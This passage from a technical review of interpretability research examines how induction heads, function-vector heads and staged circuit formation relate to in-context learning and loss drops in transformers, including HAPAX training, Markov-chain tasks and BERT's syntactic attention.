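*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) provides the best evidence that induction heads carry in-context learning in larger models. Crosbie and Shutova ranked the attention heads in Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads) by prefix-matching score. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with those heads' average outputs on ordinary text, so the outputs no longer depended on the prompt. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

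Some of the tasks use invented patterns that a model is unlikely to know from its training. In one, the prompt gives examples of four-letter sequences labeled "Foo" if they repeat a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random, and the model has to label a new one. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt; guessing would give 50%.

| Pattern | Full model | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
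|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pair (X H X H) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| One letter, then another three times (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Mirrored letters (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Fruit and animal, or furniture and profession | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

Removing about 30 heads lowers the model's accuracy on the letter tasks to chance. In the last task, Crosbie and Shutova avoided examples that shared a word with the query, so the model had to match categories, not just words.

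Ordinary language tasks gave similar results. In a task that involved judging whether sentences are subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads from Llama-3-8B cut the benefit of examples in the prompt by 64%, compared with 12% when random heads were removed.

Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Doing this to the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy on the repeated-pair task to 65.3%, almost as far as removing them did. In InternLM2-20B, blocking this attention usually lowered performance more than removing the heads.

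These results show that large models rely on heads with high prefix-matching scores for some few-shot tasks. But all the tasks are classification, and the right label normally appears among the examples, so the model can answer by copying it. Crosbie and Shutova also point out that removing one mechanism cannot rule out others.

Removing one head gives less consistent results. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, removed the top induction head from each of eight small models, and copying became significantly worse in only three of them. Removing the MLP in the same layer did similar or greater damage. Other heads may have compensated, as they did in Singh and colleagues' character task.

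### Heads that encode the task

Many few-shot tasks have answers that do not appear in the prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, early:", the model should answer "late", which it cannot copy from the examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that pass on information about the task itself. Their method has three steps:

1. Give the model prompts with correct examples of a task, such as finding antonyms, and average each head's output at the last token.
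2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1.

The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer,

score = P(right answer with the head's output replaced) − P(right answer without the replacement)

averaged over many prompts and tasks. A head with a high score restores information that the shuffled examples no longer provide.

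In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring heads and added up their average outputs for each task. They called each sum a function vector. Adding a task's function vector to the model's internal vector at the last token of a prompt without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, function vectors from 100 heads raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only questions that the model could answer with ten examples in its prompt.

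Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed the phrase 'The word "x", means' with the opposite of x, but it did so 55% of the time when given the antonym vector. The vector's encoding of the task therefore does not depend on the layout of the examples.

Function-vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, where an induction head would also attend. However, Todd and colleagues found that some of these heads do not behave like induction heads on other repeated text. Their study did not determine how much the two groups overlap.

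### Separating the two types of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for both types and took the top 2% for each. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%.

Induction scores and function-vector scores are still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads have higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads rank similarly high on function-vector scores. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores can therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

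When Yin and Steinhardt removed either induction heads or function-vector heads, they spared the top 2% of heads of the other type. They used 26 tasks to identify function-vector heads and 19 others to measure the effect of removing heads, with ten examples per prompt.

Without the exclusion, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, consistent with Crosbie and Shutova's results. With the exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy a lot. Induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the difference between them grew with model size.

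This may explain Crosbie and Shutova's results, because they did not control for function-vector heads. Their attention-blocking experiment does not rule this out, because it stopped the heads from attending to the labels in the examples, and function-vector heads also attend to those labels.

However, the comparison is somewhat uneven. The function-vector score measures how much a head contributes to few-shot answers, while the induction score only measures where a head attends in random text. So it is not very surprising that the function-vector score is better at identifying heads that matter for few-shot tasks, even new ones. The exclusion also covers only the top 2% of heads by induction score, so a head just below that cutoff can still count as a function-vector head without induction, although it may do some of both.

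In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though less so as models got larger. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference measure very different things. They consider this the main reason their results differ from those of 2022, and they introduced the name "token-loss difference" to avoid confusing the two measures.

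In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, removing either type of head didn't affect the token-loss difference much more than removing random heads. That is hard to reconcile with Olsson and colleagues' finding that removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the difference. However, Olsson and colleagues kept the attention of the remaining heads fixed, and Yin and Steinhardt's models all have MLPs.

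### Heads that change roles during training

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads at eight checkpoints of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and function-vector heads near step 16,000, after about 34 billion. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function-vector scores rose gradually until the end of training.

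The bump therefore comes much too early to reflect the formation of function-vector heads. But few-shot accuracy began to rise at about when induction heads appeared, and kept rising. Induction heads may provide a basic few-shot ability that function-vector heads later improve.

Many function-vector heads started out with induction scores as high as those of the specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then declined as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They offer two conjectures:

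- Induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. A model first learns the simpler mechanism, and some heads later replace it with a more effective one. This explains the order and direction of the change, but not why some function-vector heads have low induction scores throughout training.
- Function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. Their induction scores fall because their attention is now divided between several jobs. On this view, function-vector heads that do no induction should matter less, yet removing heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage.

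Yin and Steinhardt favour the first conjecture but consider it speculative. Even if removing induction heads from a trained model has no effect, the model might have needed them earlier in training to develop its function-vector heads. Testing this requires changing the training process.

### Training a model that has no reason to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, made such a change. Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. It leaves out of the loss every token that a model could predict by induction. The token x_j at position j does not count if the same pair of neighbouring tokens has already occurred in the context, that is, if for some earlier position i

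x_{i−1} = x_{j−1} and x_i = x_j

In "Maria Lopez waved when Maria Lopez", the second "Lopez" does not count toward the loss, because "Maria Lopez" has occurred before. The second "Maria" still counts, because "when Maria" is new. The model receives the whole text either way, and only the loss calculation changes.

The rule makes induction harmful during training. A token counts toward the loss only if it differs from every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the preceding token, so exactly copying an earlier continuation is always wrong. The rule also excludes repeats of common pairs such as "of the", which a model can predict without using the earlier occurrence.

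Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion parameters, using the Pythia settings and the same 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX left out 31.7% of those tokens. To test copying, the team repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens and had each model predict the last token of the second copy. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

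In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads suddenly reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. In the HAPAX model, only one head passed 80%, and its score rose gradually over about 1,800 steps. The HAPAX heads that best attended to the right token also often failed to copy it. Of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered that token's probability, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

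Learning from fewer tokens might by itself make a model learn to copy later. To check this, the team trained a third model for 5,000 steps and left out the same number of tokens from each context, chosen at random.

| Model at step 5,000 | Accuracy at repeating random tokens | Validation loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens left out | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

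So the effect on copying depends on which tokens HAPAX leaves out, not how many. The control covers only the period when induction heads normally form, so it cannot show how leaving out a third of the tokens affects few-shot ability over longer training.

### Few-shot learning without the jump

Şahin and colleagues tested few-shot learning on 34 tasks that call for more than copying, such as giving a country's capital or the past tense of a verb. Each prompt contained five examples. In tasks with only a few possible answers, the right answer often appears in the examples by chance, so a model can succeed by copying it. The team therefore also tested the models on prompts that never contained the right answer.

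| Type of task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Grammar and word meaning (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering questions about longer texts (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
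| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The overall averages are similar when the answer may appear in the prompt, and the HAPAX model is clearly ahead when the answer is excluded. But excluding the answer also puts a model that copies at a disadvantage. In the sentiment task, for example, if the right label is "positive", all the examples must have other labels. The ordinary model's accuracy on this task falls from 64.6% to 2.7%, probably because it copies one of the wrong labels, so the low score reflects its tendency to copy more than its understanding of sentiment.

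The grammar and translation tasks allow a fairer comparison, because the answer almost never appears in their examples. The HAPAX model does better on both. It gives the right past tense 78% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model. So strong copying is not necessary for these tasks, at least in models of this size, and may even hurt performance.

The HAPAX model does worse on tasks where it should copy. When asked to pick the first of three listed words, it is right 19% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary model.

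The HAPAX model also developed function-vector heads, and removing them reduced its few-shot accuracy more than removing its heads with high prefix-matching scores did. This is evidence against the stronger form of Yin and Steinhardt's first conjecture, that a model must develop strong induction heads before it can develop function-vector heads. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* showed that syntactic attention was necessary for later grammatical ability in masked-word models, but Şahin and colleagues found no comparable dependence of function-vector heads on strong induction heads.

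When the answer was not in the prompt, both models began to learn the tasks at about the same time. In two further pairs of runs, accuracy in this setting stayed below 3% until step 3,000, or about 6 billion tokens, and then rose in both models. In the ordinary models, the rise came well after the jump in the token-loss difference.

Yin and Steinhardt saw few-shot accuracy begin to rise earlier, when induction heads appeared. They used many of the same tasks but did not exclude the answer from the examples, so some of the early improvement may have come from copying. Their widely spaced checkpoints and larger number of examples could also contribute to the difference in timing.

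### Why the token-loss difference jumps

In one of the additional ordinary runs, the token-loss difference rose to 0.45 nats by step 1,600 and then stayed near 0.42, close to the 0.4 nats in the 2022 study. In the corresponding HAPAX run, it stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning the model predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. By this measure alone, the HAPAX model would seem to have no in-context learning, even though it does well on many few-shot tasks.

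Copying helps more often late in a text. In the web text of Aoyama and colleagues, the share of tokens that complete a repeated pair is about five times as high in sequences of 1,024 tokens as in sequences of 64. Suppose that c₅₀ and c₅₀₀ are the shares of copyable tokens at the two positions, and that learning to copy lowers the loss on each such token by g nats. The token-loss difference then rises by

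g · (c₅₀₀ − c₅₀)

Suppose, for example, that 5% of tokens are copyable at position 50 and 25% at position 500, and that copying lowers the loss on each copyable token by 2 nats. Average loss then falls by 0.1 nats at position 50 and 0.5 nats at position 500, so the difference between them changes by 0.4 nats without any other new ability. HAPAX training has the opposite effect, because the model learns to avoid copyable tokens, which are more common at position 500.

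Şahin and colleagues therefore recalculated the token-loss difference using only texts where copying could not correctly predict either the 50th or the 500th token, so that c₅₀ and c₅₀₀ were both zero. On these texts, even the ordinary model showed no jump. Its token-loss difference rose gradually and did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model's.

Leaving out copyable tokens removes the direct benefit of copying, but if a more general form of in-context learning had arrived at the same time as induction heads, the other tokens should still have shown a jump. The lack of one suggests that the sudden change comes mainly from copying, while other uses of the context develop more slowly. It also weakens the idea that the bump marks the point where many different mechanisms become possible at once, because those mechanisms should have helped with tokens the model could not copy.

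The HAPAX results support the link between induction heads and the bump itself. Leaving copyable tokens out of the loss removed both the sudden formation of induction heads and the jump in the token-loss difference, while leaving out random tokens had almost no effect on the loss or on copying. Olsson and colleagues were therefore probably right about what changes during the bump, but their claim holds better for the token-loss difference they measured than for few-shot learning.

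### What HAPAX leaves unsettled

HAPAX weakens induction but doesn't eliminate it. The final model still repeats random tokens far better than chance, so a small amount of induction could have helped the other abilities develop.

Part of the remaining prefix matching may come from the random initial weights. Şahin and colleagues took the output of layer 4 from the ordinary model at step 5,000, which contains information about previous tokens, and fed it into the later layers of an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some of the heads that responded most were also among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of training. Models can learn to record the previous token for reasons other than copying, such as combining word fragments, and some heads may then pick up that information even if training doesn't reward copying.

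The team also tried to suppress induction more directly, without success. When they penalised the usual attention pattern, the model learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position. When they reset a head's weights whenever its prefix-matching score went above 0.3, the model developed about three times as many heads near that threshold as an ordinary model.

A stricter version of HAPAX also leaves out near-repetitions, such as "National" with and without a space in front. It excludes 52.5% of the tokens and lowers accuracy at repeating random tokens by 89%. Few-shot accuracy falls to 10.9%, or 12.8% without the answer in the prompt, though the model is still about as good as the ordinary one at naming capitals and better at translation. The drop in few-shot accuracy could mean that few-shot learning needs some copying, or only that the model lost too much of its training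 signal. A control with 52.5% of tokens left out at random would help distinguish these explanations.

The main comparison also uses only one random seed. Two additional seeds showed the same general pattern, but used different hardware and numerical precision. At 2.8 billion parameters, HAPAX scored 25.2% and the ordinary model 23.0%, or 30.3% and 18.4% with the answer excluded. Both model sizes are small by current standards, and many of the tasks are still too hard for these models. More complex few-shot abilities in larger models could depend on copying in ways these tasks would not reveal.

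### Adding text that rewards copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, gave some models extra practice at copying. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, either on natural text alone or on natural text with added snippets. In the simplest version, each snippet was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet preceded about half of the natural passages, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

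In the two smaller models, the snippets moved induction activity to earlier layers and spread it over slightly more heads. Few-shot results on standard benchmarks hardly changed at any model size. On a set of word and letter tasks, the snippets made little difference to the smaller models, but the 1-billion-parameter model did clearly better without them.

Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in the average score on the word and letter tasks.

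| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Added copying: induction heads removed | Added copying: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained only on natural text depend most on their strongest induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that extra copying practice creates several heads that can replace one another. They conclude more generally that a mechanism can become easier to detect without becoming more important to the model. So in studies of training drops, a rise in prefix-matching scores is not enough to show that a model has started to rely on induction for a task.

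The evidence for this is somewhat mixed. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had stronger induction heads than the models that saw snippets. The 17% improvement from removing random heads suggests that the smallest model's scores are noisy. Models can solve some of the word and letter tasks by copying, and Sabry and Belz did not separate induction heads from function-vector heads. The snippets also replaced some natural text, which could by itself explain why the largest model did worse with them.

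### Better copying with fewer induction heads

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, changed the architecture and added a separate copying component at the output. It points to earlier positions in the text and assigns probability to the tokens found there. The model then mixes this prediction with its usual one,

p = (1 − λ)·p_usual + λ·p_copy

where the model chooses λ at each position. Its training objective is still to predict the next token, with no additional reward for copying.

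When repeating short random sequences, 1.7-billion-parameter models with the copying component had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The models with the copying component still copied better. When 1,024 random tokens appeared twice, the ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8 nats on the second copy, worse than the 10.8 nats from giving every token equal probability. The corresponding model with the copying component predicted the second copy almost perfectly.

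The number of induction heads is a poor measure of how well a model can copy, at least when the architecture offers another way to do it. Copying may still matter, because the added component does much the same job as an induction head. Models with this component also scored higher on few-shot tasks in long texts, 28.3 compared with 20.7 for those with full attention. The improvement may not come from copying alone, because the models also became better at predicting tokens they did not copy. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the overall benefit to the way the component helps training signals reach the rest of the network.

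## Transformers that learn a task in several visible steps

The induction bump is a single bend in a loss curve that is already falling. On some artificial tasks, the loss of small transformers falls in several distinct steps, separated by plateaus whose heights researchers can calculate from the data. These tasks make it easier to check whether each drop corresponds to a new circuit and to ask why the drops come in a particular order.

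### Predicting a new Markov chain each time

In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers to predict sequences generated by Markov chains, with a new chain drawn at random for each sequence. The model therefore had to estimate the probabilities from the tokens it had seen so far rather than memorise them. Most of the chains had two or three possible tokens, and the sequences were 100 tokens long.

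Suppose a chain has two tokens, A and B. B follows an A with probability 0.1, and A follows a B with probability 0.3. In the long run, 75% of the tokens are A, because at that share switches from A to B are as common as switches from B to A (0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25 × 0.3). A model could predict this chain in three ways.

| Strategy | Probability of B after A | Probability of B after B | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
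| Uniform guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Single-token counts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.562 |
| Pair counts | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.397 |

The second loss is −0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25. The third is a weighted average of the loss after an A (0.325 nats) and the loss after a B (0.611 nats), which is 0.75 × 0.325 + 0.25 × 0.611 = 0.397 nats. No model can achieve a lower average loss than this, because the remaining loss is due to chance.

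These values assume a very long sequence. In a short one, the best estimate of the probability of switching to a given token is (c + 1)/(n + k), where n is the number of times the current token has appeared earlier in the sequence, c is the number of those times the given token came next, and k is the number of possible tokens. With two possible tokens, if B has followed A once in nine cases, the estimate is 2/11, or 0.18, instead of the true 0.1. The real plateaus are also averages over many different chains.

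Edelman and colleagues found that two-layer attention-only transformers go through the three strategies in this order. The loss drops almost immediately from the uniform level to the level of single-token counts, improves only slightly for a long time, and then drops close to the best possible value. The models' predictions confirm this order, since they are closest to those based on single-token counts during the plateau and shift from these towards those based on pair counts during the second drop.

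The attention patterns also change, starting out uniform and ending as an induction circuit whose second layer attends to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Averaging over these tokens gives the pair frequencies, so Edelman and colleagues call the result a statistical induction head. One-layer transformers never did noticeably better than single-token counts, even with eight times as much training. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, although the loss dropped at different times.

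When each token depended on the previous two, a transformer with three heads per layer went through four stages. It first guessed uniformly, then used counts of single tokens, then of pairs, and finally of triples. Models with only one head per layer did not get past pair counts.

### How one layer waits for the other

Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified linear model to explain the order. One set of weights controls how far back the first layer attends, and another controls which tokens the second layer matches. The first training update pushes the second layer in the right direction, since the weights for matching identical tokens grow about four times as much as the others. But it pushes the first layer mainly towards attending to the current position. The first layer's weight for attending one token back grows the most only at the second update, when the second layer has begun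 to match tokens.

The calculation also predicts a strange intermediate pattern, in which the first layer favours looking back an odd number of tokens. A chain that switches in both directions with the same probability p shows why. Let λ = 1 − 2p. If the model finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token m places after it, it is right with probability

½(1 + λ^(m+1))

For p = 0.1, this is 82%, 76% and 70% at distances of one, two and three. For p = 0.9, it is 82%, 24% and 70%. Odd distances therefore help in both chains, while at a distance of two the gain for p = 0.1 cancels the loss for p = 0.9. Edelman and colleagues saw the same pattern of odd distances in real transformers shortly before the second drop.

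However, the simplified model spends little or no time relying on single-token counts, so it explains the long plateau less well than it explains why one layer learns before the other.

### Does the simpler solution cause a delay?

If both switching probabilities are equal, A and B are equally common, and predicting from single-token counts is no better than guessing. Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains close to this case and tested them on the original mixture. These models learned much faster, without a long plateau. The researchers concluded that the single-token solution may delay the better one. The abstract of a later workshop version of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* drops the "may" and states that simpler solutions cause a delay.

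The experiment doesn't fully isolate this effect, because the new chains also make the current token more informative about the next one. In chains generated with the recipe in the paper's appendix, the probability of a given next token differs by about 0.5 on average between the two possible current tokens, compared with 0.33 in the original two-token chains. Learning pair counts therefore lowers the loss by more, which could speed up training even if the simpler solution didn't slow it down.

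By contrast, an early partial solution helped the network reach the full one in Reddy's task and with the staircase functions of Abbe and colleagues. Whether a partial solution helps thus seems to depend on whether the full solution can reuse it.

### Why training can stall at a partial solution

In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) study a task where each token depends on the previous three. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, so a 2-gram solution uses pair counts and a 3-gram solution uses triple counts. The plateaus in their loss curve match the losses of the 1-gram, 2-gram and 3-gram solutions, and the final level matches that of the 4-gram solution. They give a reason for the plateaus by proving that the shorter solutions are nearly stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes.

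Their proof starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight θ,

∂L/∂θ = average of Σₛ (p_model(s) − p_true(s)) · ∂ ln p_model(s)/∂θ

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens s. The first factor is the model's error, and the second measures how its prediction responds to a change in the weight.

Suppose the true probability of A after a B is 0.9 if the token before the B was A and 0.1 if it was B, and that both cases are equally common. A model that uses only pair counts predicts 0.5, which is 0.4 too low in the first case and 0.4 too high in the second. For a weight that shifts both predictions equally, these errors cancel in the gradient, so changing the weight gains nothing.

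To separate the two cases, the model needs a first-layer head that fetches the token two places back, and second-layer weights that use it. In the pair-count solution that Varre and colleagues construct, both are zero, so a small change to either alone has no effect. Plateaus in saddle-to-saddle theory arise in much the same way, from small weights that multiply one another.

The gradient vanishes only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely sharp attention, so the points are only "near-stationary". The proof uses a simplified two-layer transformer and does not show whether training will reach these points, how long it will stay there, or how it will leave.

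It does not determine the order of the steps either. Under some extra assumptions, a solution that matches only the token two places back is also nearly stationary, and neither position is more important than the other in these randomly generated tasks. Yet in the run that Varre and colleagues show, with a 3-gram task and two first-layer heads, both heads first attended to the previous token, and one later moved to the token before that.

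### Three circuits for one task

In these Markov tasks, each step extends the same kind of counting. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the model's circuits differ more from step to step. A prompt contains four items with their labels, followed by a fifth item whose label the model must predict. The labels follow one of three fixed tasks, each of which labels the same 64 items differently. This loosely resembles a prompt that pairs countries with either their capitals or their currencies. After "Peru: Lima, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:", the model has to recognise that the task is capitals and then recall Nairobi, which it cannot copy from the prompt.

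The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP. Its accuracy rises in three phases, and the loss drops in each one.

| Phase | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Final item attends to itself | Final item attends to itself |
| 2 | About 75% | Final item attends to the labels | Final item attends to itself |
| 3 | 100% | Each label attends to its item | Final item attends to the labels |

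In phase 1, the model ignores the examples. It has memorised the final item's label under each task but can't determine which task applies, so it is right about a third of the time. In phase 2, it also uses the labels in the prompt, but not how they are paired with items. In phase 3, the first layer joins each label to its item, as a previous-token head would, and the second layer uses the resulting pairs to identify the task.

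Labels alone help because they can rule out answers. Minegishi and colleagues calculated by how much in a simpler version with two tasks, K items and K labels, in which no label repeats within a task. The final item then has two possible labels. If one of them appears in the prompt, it belongs to another item, so the other label must be correct. The prompt shows four of the K − 1 other items, so this happens with probability 4/(K − 1). Otherwise the model has to guess, and its accuracy is

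½ + 2/(K − 1)

or 79% for 8 items, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Models restricted to the phase 2 attention pattern matched this formula almost exactly. The formula does not cover the 75% plateau in the main experiment, which has three tasks and only half as many labels as items.

Several tests connect the circuits to the phases. The attention patterns change at the same training steps as the accuracy. When Minegishi and colleagues shuffled the labels among the examples in the prompt, accuracy on the shuffled prompts rose as the model entered phase 2, as expected from a circuit that ignores which label goes with which item.

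The strongest test restricted each network to one phase's attention pattern from the start of training. Networks with the phase 1 or phase 2 pattern levelled off at about that phase's accuracy, while the network with the phase 3 pattern reached 100% in a single jump. Like the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, this is causal evidence that the circuits limit accuracy.

### What puts the steps in order

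That last result also means the final circuit does not need the earlier ones. Changing the data can also make an ordinary network skip phases, which supports this. With 128 or 256 items, the network goes directly from phase 1 to phase 3, probably because labels alone then rule out too few answers to be worth using. When items of the same kind vary too much to memorise easily, both early phases disappear. With only one task, there is nothing to infer and accuracy rises in a single phase. The early circuits therefore seem to come first because they are easier to learn and already lower the loss, rather than because the final circuit is built from them.

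Unequal importance can also determine the order of learning, as it did for the three groups of earlier tokens in the task of Yüksel and colleagues. With fewer training sequences, their model completed fewer stages before its performance on new sequences stopped improving. With 600 sequences, it attended mainly to the two most influential groups and gave the third very little weight.

The clearest example of later steps actually depending on earlier ones is a retrieval task in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024). The model has to follow a chain of references, as in "a = 3, b = a, c = b, what is c?", although the inputs are random vectors. Muşat trained a transformer with 24 layers and one head per layer on chains with four links. After about 450 passes through the data with little progress, an induction circuit formed abruptly in layers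 14 and 21 and found the first link. A head in layer 22 soon used that circuit's output to find the second link. Heads in layers 23 and 24 then built on the earlier heads to find the third and fourth, so the induction circuit contributes to every step.

Dependence between skills determined the order of the steps, but the model could learn them only because Muşat's training task rewarded each one. The model had to output every link in the chain, so finding the first one lowered the loss even before it could find the rest. When the target was only the last link, all 64 models failed to learn even three-link chains, whether they had one layer or eight.

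The steps may also depend on shortcuts that the designer did not have in mind. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, used a game in which potions turn one stone into another. Each round has eight stones, arranged like the corners of a cube, and each potion moves a stone along one edge. The prompt shows the effects of all potions except one pair, and the model has to work out what a missing potion does. Without that pair, the cube falls into two halves, and the answer always lies in the opposite half from the starting stone. Saha and colleagues split the accuracy into three factors:

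P(correct) = P(one of the eight stones) × P(right half, given one of the eight) × P(exact stone, given the right half)

The model first learned to choose among the eight stones, out of 108 in the whole game, which gives an accuracy of 12.5%. It then learned to pick the exact stone within the correct half, but still chose the half at chance, so it was right about half the time. It learned to choose the half last, so it did not follow the left-to-right order one might expect.

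Every stone has a reward value that a potion can change by only one level, which helps the model find the starting stone's neighbours without knowing the layout of the cube. Two of the three neighbours are in the wrong half, and accuracy at choosing the half fell for a while as the model began to favour neighbours. When Saha and colleagues hid the starting stone's reward during testing, accuracy at choosing the half was at every checkpoint higher than accuracy at picking the exact stone. This shows that the model relied on the reward throughout training, but not that it would have learned in a different order if trained without it.

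The evidence for circuits is weaker here than in the other studies because Saha and colleagues did not identify the components responsible for any stage. They did find that freezing a layer soon after the first stage delayed or prevented the later stages. Only about 7% of the runs on this version of the task reached the last stage, and the main analysis uses the run that converged earliest for each of three random seeds.

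### When steps and circuits do not match

Even in these controlled tasks, a step does not always correspond to one new circuit. In the Markov task, the second drop needs heads in two layers, and neither can produce pair counts alone. In the 3-gram run of Varre and colleagues, two heads perform the same function during the middle plateau, and the last drop comes when one of them switches to a different function.

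All the heads in Yüksel and colleagues' model can also change in a single step, even though only one of them moves its attention. When that head starts to learn a new group of tokens, it still attends partly to the old group, which adds an unwanted term to the prediction. The other heads cancel this term by changing what they copy from the old group.

Circuits can also form without a visible step. When Minegishi and colleagues gave their model two heads per layer instead of one, its accuracy rose smoothly. One pair of heads, with one head in each layer, kept using only the final item, while the other pair developed the full phase 3 circuit. This second pair passed through the phase 2 pattern around step 30,000 without a jump in accuracy.

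## The drop in BERT's loss when it learns syntax

Apart from the induction bump, the main example of a loss drop linked to new internal structure in a model trained on natural text comes from BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT learns to fill in hidden tokens, about 15% of each passage, using the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. For *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, first posted in 2023, Angelica Chen, Naomi Saphra and three co-authors trained BERT from scratch with three random seeds. In each run, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, or roughly 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens into training. The researchers link this drop to attention heads that follow the grammar of a sentence.

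### Scoring attention against parsed sentences

In a dependency parse, every word except the main one has a parent, the word it belongs to grammatically. In "The old dog chased cats", the parent of "The" and "old" is "dog", and the parent of "dog" and "cats" is "chased". Some of BERT's heads specialise in such links. For example, one might connect adjectives to their nouns and another objects to their verbs. This specialisation is called syntactic attention structure.

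To measure it, the team uses each head to guess parents. The guess for word i is the word j with the largest value of

max(aᵢⱼ, aⱼᵢ)

where aᵢⱼ is the attention from i to j, so attention in either direction counts. For each type of link, they keep the head that guesses best. The score is the share of words whose parents these heads get right, measured on 1,000 parsed documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. If the heads find the parents of "The", "old" and "dog" but not of "cats", the score is 75%.

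The score describes a group of heads rather than a single circuit. Like the prefix-matching score, it measures only where heads attend, not how the model uses the information.

The team measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a test made of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other is not, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". BERT does not directly give a probability for a whole sentence, so the team hides one token at a time and adds up the results:

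score = Σᵢ ln P(token i | all other tokens)

The model passes if the grammatical sentence gets the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

### Two events in one drop

To date a sudden change in some measure f, the team looks for the point of greatest acceleration:

break(f, Δ) = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The first bracket is the change just after step t, and the second is the change just before it. Suppose Δ is 5,000 steps and a score is 10% at step 15,000, 12% at step 20,000, 40% at step 25,000 and 42% at step 30,000. The expression equals 28 − 2 = 26 points at step 20,000 and 2 − 28 = −26 points at step 25,000, so the formula gives step 20,000, where the rise begins. For a falling loss, the formula gives the end of the drop, so finding the start requires reversing the expression's sign.

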